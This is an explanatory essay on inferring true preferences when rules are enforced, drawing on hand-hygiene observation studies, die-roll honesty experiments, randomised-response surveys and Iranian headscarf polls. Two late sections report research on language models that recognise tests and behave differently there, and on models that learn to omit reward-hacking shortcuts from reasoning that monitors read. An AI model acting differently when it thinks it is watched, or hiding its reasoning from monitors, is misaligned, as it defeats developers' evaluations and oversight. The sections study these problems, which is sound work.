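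Comparing people with different histories avoids some of this. Suppose that when the fine ends, some walkers have lived near the park for two years and others for ten, and all had *v* = 0 when they arrived. If *v* drifts by 0.2 a year, 40% of the newer residents will cross and 12% of the older ones. If the dislike of grass has nothing to do with the warden, the two groups should cross equally often. Both groups face the same weather and hear the same announcement, so neither can explain a difference. Age could explain one, because long-standing residents tend to be older, so the learner should compare people of the same age who arrived at different times.

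This comparison fails if newcomers pick up the local taste quickly. Leibo and colleagues conjecture that people who join a population will adopt its norms, even if they only see others receive sanctions. After a year or two the newcomers might avoid the grass as much as everyone else, and the learner would mistake a taste the warden created for one that was always there. A better comparison group would come from a similar town that never had a fine.

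The age at which people live under a rule may also matter more than the number of years they do. *Constructive Alignment* cites the political scientist Ronald Inglehart's argument that conditions early in life form people's core values, so a society changes as new generations replace old ones. If this applies to the lawn fine, the learner needs to compare people who grew up under the fine with people who grew up after it, and may have to wait twenty years for the second group. No woman under forty has lived in Iran without the headscarf rule, and Iranian women who grew up abroad differ in many other ways.

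Choices that the rule doesn't cover can provide evidence sooner, because a learner can observe them while the rule is still enforced. Elster observes that adaptive preferences tend to change more than the constraint requires. Walkers who have come to dislike the lawn may also avoid a meadow where nobody has ever been fined. If long-standing residents avoid the meadow more than newcomers of the same age do, internalisation is a likely reason. Bechtel and colleagues ran a similar check in Vaud, where voting in other elections remained voluntary. Turnout in those elections rose mainly when they fell on the same day as a compulsory vote, and the law had no notable effect on how many petitions people signed.

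## Watching when people believe no one is watching

If a learner can see what people do when they believe they are alone, it may not need a reform, or the twenty years it may take for a generation to grow up without the rule. While the warden is at lunch each day, the same walkers pass the same lawn under the same rule for half an hour, with little chance of a fine. What they want has no time to change, and nobody has announced anything that might change it.

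The idea is at least as old as Plato. In Book II of *The Republic*, Glaucon tells Socrates about Gyges, a shepherd who finds a gold ring that can make him invisible and uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the kingdom. Glaucon imagines giving one such ring to a just man and another to an unjust man, and watching what they do. He presents the view, which he says is not his own, that both would steal and kill as they pleased, because people act justly only when it isn't safe to do otherwise.

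Glaucon also sees that ordinary life can't settle the matter, because a just man with a good reputation collects honours and rewards, and nobody can tell whether he cares about justice or about those. He therefore proposes a second test, in which the just man lives with a reputation for the worst injustice and suffers for it. The ring removes the penalty for the unjust act, whereas the bad reputation brings the same penalty whatever the man does. In both cases the penalty no longer favours one act over the other, so the choice depends only on *v*. Similarly, a warden who fined every walker £40 at the gate, whichever way they then went, would no longer deter anyone from crossing the grass.

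As Case (2022) explains in *Why be Moral?*, Plato's own answer is that people should do right even with the ring, but that leaves open how many would.

### Unseen by everyone except the learner

Let *q* be the perceived chance of being caught and *K* the penalty if caught, so that *c* = *qK*. If *q* falls to zero, the log-odds of crossing equal *v*. If *q* falls to a known fraction of its usual level above zero, the learner can use the formulas for two enforcement regimes.

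Misjudging what walkers believe causes the same problem here as it did when the council halved the fine. Take walkers with *v* = 0 and a usual sanction of 3.89. If they think they are alone, half of them cross. If they suspect there is still a tenth of the usual chance of a fine, 40% cross, and a learner that assumes they feel safe will conclude that they mildly dislike the grass. As long as being seen only deters people, the error always runs in this direction, so the crossing rate of walkers assumed to feel safe puts a lower limit on *v*. Where a rule requires an act instead of forbidding it, unwatched compliance puts an upper limit on how much people want to comply.

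The harder condition to meet is that the learner must still see the act, which makes the learner a witness. Glaucon does not address this problem when he proposes to watch two invisible men. Real learners have to hide, look for traces afterwards (such as footprints in the dew), or collect information that shows how a group behaved without revealing what any individual did.

### Hand washing in hospitals

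Hospital staff should clean their hands at set moments, for example before touching a patient. In *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2018) studied how often staff at a large teaching hospital in Taiwan did so. (The Hawthorne effect is the change in people's behaviour when they know they are being observed.) Some observers, mostly nurses, watched openly. Others, mostly medical students on placement, watched in secret, memorising a short code for each event and writing it down later. Both groups of observers had nearly the same training and passed the same tests.

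Over 15 months, Wu and colleagues recorded 31,522 occasions for hand cleaning. They then paired open observations with secret ones from the same department, occupation, type of location and shift, which left 3,047 pairs.

| Staff or place | Cleaned hands, open observer | Cleaned hands, secret observer |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 78% | 55% |
| Nurses | 84% | 54% |
| Physicians | 68% | 57% |
| Intensive care | 81% | 69% |
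| Outpatient clinics | 65% | 24% |

A learner using the open record would conclude that nurses care much more about clean hands than physicians do. In the secret record, physicians clean their hands as often as nurses or slightly more often. Knowing they are observed raises the log-odds of hand cleaning by about 1.5 among nurses and 0.45 among physicians, so the same correction for both groups would not fix the open figures.

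Fear of a reprimand does not explain all of the gap. Wu and colleagues suspect that the students, who earned 30 cents for every occasion they reported, favoured busy periods, when staff clean their hands less. An observer may also remind a distracted nurse who already wants clean hands, and that part of the gap has nothing to do with sanctions.

However, a student on the ward might still notice what staff do. Open observation typically gives rates 1.6 to 3.1 times as high as electronic monitoring does, but in this study it gave a rate only 43% higher than secret observation. Wu and colleagues infer that secrecy may reduce the Hawthorne effect without removing it. If so, and setting aside any bias towards busy periods, 55% overestimates what staff would do entirely alone.

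In one study that Wu and colleagues review, electronically monitored hand-hygiene dispensers registered 21 uses an hour when staff were under observation and 8 when they were not. A dispenser doesn't register the times when somebody should have used it and didn't. *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting* points out that only direct observation covers all five of the moments when staff should clean their hands. Some of the difference between observers' and sensors' results may therefore come from what each can count.

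The *SHEA/IDSA/APIC Practice Recommendation*, guidance from American infection-control societies, advises against using open observation to measure routine hand cleaning. It also warns that secret observation becomes biased once staff realise who the observers are. If a hospital uses secret observation often enough, its staff will come to suspect every student of being an observer.

### A die that only one person sees

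The researcher doesn't have to hide in an experiment that Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi introduced in 2013. Participants roll a die in private and report the number, and the researcher pays them that amount. They should tell the truth, but they know nobody can prove any single report false.

The researcher can still estimate how many people lied. If 600 people each roll a fair die, about 100 will get a 1, the worst result. If only 40 report a 1, and none of them are lying, then about 60 of the 100 who rolled it lied. Chance decided who rolled a 1, so those 100 are a fair sample of all participants, and the researcher can conclude that about 60% of them would lie if they rolled the worst number. But the researcher can't tell which of the people who reported a 6 lied.

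The estimate needs a large group because it depends on a small fraction of the results. With 600 participants, the 95% confidence interval extends about 12 percentage points either side of 60%. With 60 participants, it extends about 38 points. The blog post *Meaningless Means #3* (Joe, Leif and Uri, 2023) describes a study in which 60 students each tossed a coin four times and earned a euro for every tail. Nobody reported zero tails, so a later meta-analysis recorded that everyone had lied. But even if every student had been honest, only about four would have been expected to report zero tails.

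*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies of this kind, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries, and found that people lie surprisingly little. It put all the reports on a scale where 0 is the average expected if everyone is honest, +1 means everyone claims the best result, and −1 means everyone claims the worst. The average was 0.234. For a die that pays its face value, that is an average report of about 4.1, compared with 3.5 if everyone were honest and 6 if everyone cared only about money. Raising the maximum gain from a few cents to $50 made no difference. In experiments with repeated coin tosses, fewer than one participant in 20 claimed to win every time.

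This is evidence against the view that nobody stays honest when it is safe to cheat, though $50 is a smaller temptation than a kingdom. It is weaker evidence about how honest people are in general. *The Truth About Lies*, by Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, combined 565 experiments and estimated that 52% of participants lied about die rolls and 30% about coin flips. Joe and colleagues object that such averages depend on which experiments researchers happened to run. Of the 163 coin-flip results, 48 came from a single project that offered a chocolate as the prize, and one die-roll study tested 12 Franciscan nuns. After correcting some errors in response, Gerlach and colleagues still estimated 50% for die rolls and 30% for coin flips, but they agreed that the averages reflect the particular incentives and people studied.

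The chocolate raises the same problem as the lawn. Someone who truthfully reports a losing toss may hate lying or may not want the chocolate. The experiment removes the risk of being caught, but a learner who doesn't know how much people want the prize can't tell how much they gave up by being honest.

### What still holds people back

Even with a private die, people report more 5s than chance would produce. Abeler and colleagues suggest that some liars may expect a 6 to look suspicious, while others may not want to stray too far from the truth. Fear of suspicion is a sanction, but discomfort at telling a bigger lie arguably isn't. On the lawn, a similar uncertainty can change the forecast completely. Suppose that 2% of walkers cross in view of the warden and about half cross when they believe the warden has gone. All these explanations fit:

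| What still restrains walkers out of sight | *v* | In view | Out of sight | After repeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 2% | 50% | 50% |
| Doubt that they are alone (a fine seems a third as likely as usual) | 2 | 2% | 51% | 88% |
| Guilt about breaking a rule, with a weight of 2 | 2 | 2% | 50% | 88% |
| Habit of taking the path, with a weight of 2 | 2 | 2% | 50% | 50% at first, 88% once the habit fades |

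Doubt is the easiest of these to classify. It is a remaining part of *c*, and hiding the observer better or making the absence more convincing would reduce it.

Habit is harder to classify, because someone who turns onto the gravel without thinking is neither weighing up a fine nor expressing a preference for gravel. The learner can count habit as part of *v* when forecasting next week's crossings, but probably shouldn't when forecasting crossings several years after repeal, unless the habit has become a preference through internalisation.

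Belief in a divine observer keeps *q* high wherever the warden is. Adeimantus, Glaucon's brother, raises the objection that nobody can deceive the gods, and a believer who put on the ring would still expect punishment. Because *c* depends on what people believe, this fear counts as a sanction, although the council didn't create it and can't remove it. (Adeimantus adds that, according to the poets, sacrifices can win the gods over, which would reduce *K*.) Repeal ends the fear of crossing if the god only commands obedience to local by-laws, but not if the god forbids trampling on living things.

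People disagree most about guilt. Adeimantus says that if parents had praised justice for its own sake, everyone "would have been his own watchman". Guilt belongs in *c* if we take this inner watchman literally, as an enforcer who catches and punishes every offence, and in *v* if we say that people who would feel guilty on the grass value crossing less. The popular opinion that Glaucon reports, that justice is a burden people bear for the sake of its rewards, fits the first account. Socrates, who counts justice among the things worth having both for themselves and for their results, would presumably prefer the second. Both accounts predict the same behaviour as each other, whether people are in view or out of sight, so we can't tell which is right by watching people.

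A learner should distinguish kinds of guilt by what would end them. Guilt about damaging the grass would remain even without the warden or the rule, so it can be included in *v*. Guilt about disobeying ends with the rule, so the learner should treat it as fixed when predicting the effect of fewer patrols but not when predicting the effect of repeal. Unwatched behaviour is therefore much better evidence about the effect of fewer patrols than about the effect of repeal.

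### The cost of hiding

Secret observation denies people the chance to decide who sees what they do. In the Taiwanese study, the hospital's review board approved the plan and the student observers signed consent forms. Asking each nurse and physician for permission at the bedside would have revealed that they were being watched. Wu and colleagues accept that other hospitals and countries may find the method unacceptable.

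The harm depends partly on where the information goes. An anonymous count of clean hands poses little threat to anyone. A learner that secretly recorded which women in Iran took off their headscarves on empty streets would be creating evidence that the police could use, whatever the learner's own purpose. If people found out, they would also have reason to feel watched where they had felt safe, which would raise *c* in exactly the moments the learner needed.

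Dice experiments avoid most of this, because the participants know the arrangement and no report incriminates anyone. But the learner can't tell what any one person wants. Results for the group may be enough for a council deciding whether to lift a ban, but not for an assistant planning one walker's route.

### Language models that recognise a test

AI developers have a version of this problem with language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. They hope that a model that behaves well in tests before release will also behave well in use. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) compares a scheming model to a stock trader who breaks the law but looks, from outside, as lawful as an honest one. If a model can tell a test from real use, its behaviour in the test resembles that of the nurses who knew they were being observed.

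Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 12 models by asking them which of 746 transcripts came from tests (413) and which from real use (333). A model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three major companies scored higher than its predecessors.

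A model that can tell transcripts of tests from those of real use when asked may not consider the question unprompted, so Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper bound on how often models recognise tests, provided the models answer honestly. Counting how often a model's written reasoning mentions that it may be in a test gives a lower bound. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cautions that the absence of such remarks isn't evidence that a model is unaware.

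The rate of such remarks depends heavily on the test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found an extremely low rate in its environments. *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control simulated robots, found signs of suspicion in 19% of single-turn episodes and 6% of longer ones. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by the OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen in which the rate across six models ranged from 57% to 84% in the test and from 5% to 24% in comparable real use.

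The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. In *SayDo*, one model acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. Suspicion may have made it more careful, or the danger may have been most obvious in the episodes that aroused suspicion. An experiment that varies what the model knows avoids this ambiguity. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) told models, in a line added to one task, that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With that line, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took an illegitimate shortcut in 7% of runs, down from 34%, while the previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The results come from a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls them very tentative.

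*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites other experiments in which adding or deleting a model's remarks about being tested had at most small effects on its answers. It also cites work in which researchers changed models' awareness of being tested more directly, and the effects differed between models in size and direction.

Hsu and Arnesen tested whether six models respect warnings and found a gap in the opposite direction from the nurses'. All six did worse in the test than in comparable real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points. A model's guess about the test's purpose seems to have mattered more than whether it noticed that it was being tested. Models succeeded in 61% of runs in which they guessed the purpose correctly and 23% of runs in which they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. The test cases only approximately matched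 the real ones.

With people, the learner could assume that being watched pushes them towards compliance, so their unwatched behaviour limits *v* from one side. The results for language models don't support even that assumption. A good test score could overstate or understate how well a model behaves in use, and the developer can't tell which from the score. But OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that the models that did better in the warnings test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was of some use for ranking them. Open observation, by contrast, gave a misleading comparison of nurses and physicians.

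Developers can also examine records of how a model behaves in real use. But companies monitor real use too, and Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic accepts in its 2026 risk report that models may understand this monitoring better than researchers believe. A model that expected monitoring everywhere might behave equally well in tests and in real use. The developer would then find no gap, but still would not know how the model would behave if it expected no monitoring.

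## Asking people what they would do without the rule

The learner could stop walkers at the café and ask whether they would cross the lawn if there were no fine, instead of watching them in secret while the warden is at lunch. This is a counterfactual query, a question about what someone would do under different enforcement. The council doesn't have to change anything, and walkers who want to keep their preferences private can decline to answer.

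### What an answer adds

However many walks are recorded, the record depends only on the difference between *v* and *c*, but an honest answer about a walk without the fine depends on *v* alone. The three explanations that predict the same 2% of crossings predict different answers. If people dislike the grass, 2% will say they would cross today without a fine. If they don't mind either way, 50% will say so, and if they want to cross, 88% will. Suppose 50 out of 100 walkers say yes. The learner can then estimate *v* at about 0 ± 0.39, and because the record gives *v* − *c* as −3.89, it can estimate *c* at about 3.89. The method also works where a fence prevents any crossings.

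A question can also specify whether to imagine removing only the enforcement or the rule itself. Walkers who feel guilty about breaking rules might cross half the time when the warden is away and 88% of the time after repeal. The learner can ask about each case separately, but watching the walkers while the warden is away reveals only the first. A woman in Iran who goes uncovered as a protest could say what she would wear if parliament repealed the law.

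The learner can rely on an answer only if the person can imagine the case, knows how they would respond, and feels safe saying so.

Someone who remembers the park without a fine can easily imagine it that way again. A woman who has never lived without a headscarf law will find the question harder, because her answer depends on details it may leave out, such as whether her relatives would still object. If respondents fill in these details differently, the learner will average answers about different situations.

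People who act out of habit find it even harder to know what they would do without the rule. Those whose wants have adapted to the rule, like Elster's fox, who stops wanting the grapes he can't reach, may answer sincerely, but they report what they want now.

The learner can check how well people predict their own behaviour by comparing their answers with what they do under the current rule. Suppose 5% of walkers say they would cross today with the fine in place, but only 2% do. They overstate their log-odds of crossing by 0.95. If 70% say they would cross without the fine, the same correction lowers the forecast to just under half. This assumes that people misjudge themselves equally in both cases, although they have practice at deciding with the fine and may have none without it.

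### Counterfactuals that a model computes

Some algorithms also use "counterfactuals", but they calculate what the person could have done and don't ask anyone. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) presents one called CF-KKT. It first learns from an expert's recorded movements how each action changes the situation. It then randomly varies the expert's actions in short stretches of the record and simulates where each variation would have led. If a variation would have earned more reward than the expert's own actions, the algorithm labels it as forbidden.

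If the expert follows the best permitted path, every path with a higher reward must break at least one constraint. If one broke none, the expert could have taken it, and the original path would not have been the best permitted one.

As in Scobee and Sastry's method, the result depends on a reward that someone specifies in advance. If crossing the lawn is worth 2, the algorithm labels the simulated walks across the grass as forbidden, but if it is worth −3.89, the algorithm labels nothing. Asking a walker provides new evidence about *v*, which the simulation can't do because it starts from an assumption about *v*.

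Zhang and colleagues found that, with the right reward, the method reduced violations by 35% to 97% on five simulated robot tasks compared with an earlier algorithm, even though the earlier one also had data from runs that might have broken the constraint. At least 92% of the simulated paths that their method selected actually broke the hidden constraint.

In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues test the algorithm without the reward's formula. They replace the formula with a neural network trained on the true reward values and, in a second version, also on how the reward changes with small changes in action. The algorithm still learns what the expert wants, from examples instead of a formula, so this test doesn't distinguish prohibited actions from unwanted ones either.

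The appendix shows how mistakes about wants lead to mistakes about rules. On one task, a four-legged robot averaged 15 violations in 1,000 steps with the true reward, 89 with the first network and 67 with the second.

### When the wish itself is risky to admit

A walker who tells an interviewer "yes, I'd cross" may wonder whether the interviewer works for the council. Where authorities punish an act, they or the neighbours often punish people for admitting they want to do it. The economist Timur Kuran calls the result preference falsification, where people misrepresent what they want because of perceived social pressure.

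In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), Kuran distinguishes a person's private preference from the public preference they express. Someone deciding what to say weighs the effect of speaking on what society decides, the effect of the answer on their reputation, and the satisfaction of being true to themselves. One voice among millions hardly affects society's decision, so people mostly weigh reputation against self-expression, and they tell the truth when they value candour more than they fear the consequences.

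If people are afraid to answer honestly, asking them has the same problem as observing their behaviour. If 20% of walkers say they would cross, that could mean that 20% want to and all of them admit it, or that 80% want to and a quarter of them admit it. The share who say yes is the product of two unknowns, just as the crossing rate depends on the difference between two unknowns. Interviewing more people only measures the 20% more precisely.

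If people have reason only to hide the wish, the 20% is a lower limit. It may not be if some walkers exaggerate, for example to persuade the council to open the lawn for their friends.

Kuran also explains how public opinion can change suddenly when private opinion has not. Speaking out becomes less dangerous as more people do it, so each person has a threshold, the number of others who must speak first. *Now Out of Never*, Kuran's 1991 article on the revolutions in Eastern Europe, illustrates this with a society of ten. If ten neighbours have thresholds of 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10, the first speaks out and nobody follows, because everyone else is waiting for at least two. If one neighbour's threshold drops from 2 to 1, that neighbour joins the first, which is enough for the third, and so on until nine of the ten have spoken. A learner that surveyed them before and after would see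 support for opening the lawn rise from 10% to 90%, and might conclude that *v* had risen sharply even though no one's wants had changed.

### Hiding one answer among many

Survey researchers have designed questions that let people tell the truth without revealing it to the interviewer. In a list experiment, the researcher randomly divides 1,000 walkers into two equal groups. The first group reads four harmless statements, such as "I own a dog" and "I came here by bus". The second group reads the same four and a fifth, "I would cross the lawn if there were no fine." Each person reports only how many of the statements are true. If the first group averages 1.90 and the second 2.35, the fifth statement accounts for the difference of 0.45, so about 45% of walkers would cross without the fine.

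Someone who reports "two" hasn't revealed which two. Someone to whom all five statements apply loses this protection, because answering "five" reveals that every statement applies. Researchers therefore choose the harmless statements so that few people would agree with all of them. They must also assume that the fifth statement doesn't change how people count the other four.

Randomised response, which Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, hides the answer with a die or a similar device. In one version, each walker rolls a die in private. Those who roll a 1 say yes whatever the truth, those who roll a 6 say no, and everyone else answers honestly. If π is the share who would cross, the share who say yes is

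1/6 + (2/3)π.

If 46.7% say yes, then π is (0.467 − 0.167)/0.667, or 45%. As in the die-roll experiments on honesty, the researcher learns about the group from the known behaviour of a fair die. But the die only partly protects each walker. People who would cross say yes five times as often as people who wouldn't, so when a walker says yes, the chance that they would cross rises from 45% to 80%. If people are told to answer honestly on only two faces, to say yes on two and to say no on two, it rises only to 62%.

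Both methods add noise, so they need more people. The table assumes that 45% would cross. For the list method, it also assumes that the number of harmless statements that apply to a person has a variance of 1.

| Method | 95% interval with 1,000 people | People needed to match 1,000 honest direct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question, answered honestly | ± 3.1 points | 1,000 |
| Die, honest answer on four faces | ± 4.6 points | About 2,300 |
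| Die, honest answer on two faces | ± 9.3 points | About 9,100 |
| List of four statements plus one | ± 13.1 points | About 18,200 |

The list experiment's extra noise can be worth accepting. If 45% of people want to cross but half of them deny it when asked directly, a direct survey of 1,000 people finds 22.5%, give or take 2.6 points. That interval excludes the true figure, which the list experiment's wider interval would usually contain.

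These methods still depend on trust. Some people who roll a 1 may refuse to say yes because they don't want a yes on record. If one walker in ten always says no, the estimate falls from 45% to 38%. A respondent who suspects that the interviewer can see the die has no reason to be more candid than before.

### Men who think they are alone

People can also fear disapproval they would not actually face. In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) studied the views of young married men in Saudi Arabia on women working outside the home. They explain that, under the custom of guardianship, a husband typically makes the final decision on whether his wife works.

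The men gave their own opinion in private and guessed how many other men like them agreed. *Understanding Cultural Constraints to Female Labor Force* (2021), a study of Qatar, reports that 87% of the Saudi men supported women working outside the home. Yet the men substantially underestimated how many others did, even among their own neighbours. A learner that saw these men's wives stay at home might infer that the husbands objected to them working, when many husbands supported it but wrongly expected their neighbours to object.

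Bursztyn and colleagues then told a random selection of the men how much support there really was. All the men could sign their wives up for a job-matching service, at some cost to themselves, and those who had heard the true figure were more willing to do so. Four months later, according to the working-paper version (Bursztyn and colleagues, 2018), their wives were also more likely to have applied and interviewed for jobs outside the home. In a separate experiment with a local company, women who learned about men's actual support switched from a job they could do at home to a better-paid one outside it.

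For the learner, this is a change in the perceived sanction with no change in the law. If the men had given their private answers only out of politeness, we would have less reason to expect them to act when they heard that other men agreed. Their signing up gives those answers some support because, unlike stating an opinion, it had consequences for them. However, hearing that most of their peers approved may have strengthened the men's own approval as well as reducing their fear, in which case *v* rose as *c* fell.

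The 87% measures what men think about women in general, so it also doesn't predict how many wives would work if nobody disapproved. A man can think women should be free to work and still prefer that his own wife stay at home, and the figure doesn't measure what wives want. Answers can also vary with the wording. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* describes a survey of male and female students at a university in Riyadh that largely replicated the underestimation of support, but found markedly different patterns when the questions were about the effect on the family.

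### What Iranians said before the patrols thinned out

Almost every woman on an Iranian street wore a headscarf before September 2022, so a learner had to ask to find out how many would rather not wear one. In *Iranians' attitudes toward religion*, Maleki and Tamimi Arab (2020) report an anonymous online survey that their Dutch-based foundation, the Group for Analyzing and Measuring Attitudes in Iran (GAMAAN), ran in June 2020. Of the respondents, 72% opposed the compulsory headscarf and 15% defended it, while 57% did not believe in wearing the hijab at all. The National Secular Society's *Poll* (2022) gives GAMAAN's figures by sex, with 74% of women and 71% of men against the law. GAMAAN polled again in February 2022, seven months before Mahsa Amini's death, and the Tony Blair Institute reports that opposition was again overwhelming among young and old, in both towns and countryside.

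Opposing the law is different from wanting to uncover. Since 72% opposed compulsion and only 57% rejected the hijab, at least 15% opposed the law without rejecting the hijab. Among people who believed in wearing it, only half supported making it compulsory. A learner that used the 72% to predict how many women would uncover would therefore have overestimated. The 57% is a closer measure, but it includes men, and some women who don't believe in the hijab may still like to wear a scarf.

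Anonymity made it safer to answer but harder to get a representative sample. GAMAAN spread its survey through Telegram, Instagram and other networks, and relied on people to pass it on. Of the nearly 40,000 usable respondents inside Iran, 68% were men and 85% had some higher education, compared with 28% of literate adults. Maleki and Tamimi Arab gave more weight to underrepresented groups and also adjusted for how people had voted in 2017. After weighting, the responses carried about as much information as 1,911 from a random sample.

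Weighting can't correct for differences within a group. If villagers who answer political surveys on Telegram are less religious than villagers who don't, giving them more weight doesn't remove the error. GAMAAN's researchers write in The Conversation that the authorities blocked one survey application and targeted at least one survey with bots, and that they had trouble gathering data from supporters of the regime.

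Surveys with more conventional methods may have the opposite bias. According to Statista, the research firm Stasis Consulting spoke to more than 1,200 adults in Iran two years after the 2022 protests began. It found that 55% disagreed at least somewhat with how the morality police treated women who broke the rule, and 37% agreed. That 37% is much higher than the 15% who had defended the law itself in GAMAAN's survey, although the protests gave little reason to expect more support for the police. The questions differ, but fear of speaking to an interviewer and too many secular respondents in the online survey could each explain part of the gap.

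Even official surveys recorded a decline in support. The broadcaster DW cites a research centre in the president's office, which found that the share of people who thought the government should not dictate women's dress rose from 34% in 2006 to 49% in 2014. *Iran says nearly half of Tehran wants to drop mandatory headscarf laws* (Beswick, 2018) attributes the 49% to the capital alone, so the figure may overstate opposition in the country as a whole. But it may also understate it, because respondents had reason to be careful with a survey from the president's office. The Iran Primer describes a study by parliament's research centre, which found that only 35% of people in 2017 valued the strict form of covering that Islamic law prescribes.

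The pro-government Fars news agency carried a figure that seems to contradict GAMAAN's. Frantzman, in *Iran media reveals 70% may oppose compulsory hijab laws*, reports that Fars quoted the head of a social affairs organisation as saying that 85% of women "believe in hijab", even though 70% of Iranians might oppose the law. The Fars figure suggests that about 15% of women would uncover if they were free to, while GAMAAN's suggests 57%. The visitor to Isfahan in early 2025 put the uncovered share there at about 40%, between the two, but one person's impression of one city isn't enough to establish which survey was more accurate.

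The surveys still did much better than the behavioural record, because GAMAAN's respondents gave a learner strong reason to expect a lot of uncovered hair once enforcement eased. To forecast how much, the learner would have needed to know how often a woman would cover her hair if the law were repealed and nobody around her minded, which none of these surveys seems to have asked.

### When training penalises the report

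Developers of language models also rely on a kind of self-report. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors check it for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to get a good score without doing the task properly. Penalties can make these reports less informative too.

Suppose a model takes 100 such shortcuts and mentions 90 of them in its reasoning. Its developer then penalises every mention, and the number of mentions falls to 40. The model may now take only 45 shortcuts, or it may still take 100 and leave 60 of them out of its reasoning. A monitor that reads only the reasoning would find 40 mentions in either case, so the drop alone doesn't show that the model has improved.

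A model can learn to hide shortcuts in this way without fearing anything, because training makes whatever leads to a penalty less common, and leaving a shortcut out of the reasoning avoids the penalty just as well as not taking it. The same would happen in the park if the council sent the warden to wherever people had said in the survey that they would like to cross. Fewer walkers would say they wanted to cross, and the council might think its patrols had stopped them wanting to.

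Google avoids "training directly against our monitors" and avoids using their outputs as a training signal, according to a company passage that Zvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on the safety documents for Google's model of that name. Zvi thinks such precautions have so far kept models' reasoning useful, but that monitoring is getting harder anyway, perhaps partly because of indirect pressure. Argon's reasoning is readable by default. The model can often evade monitoring when it has a motive to, but its performance on hard tasks then suffers.
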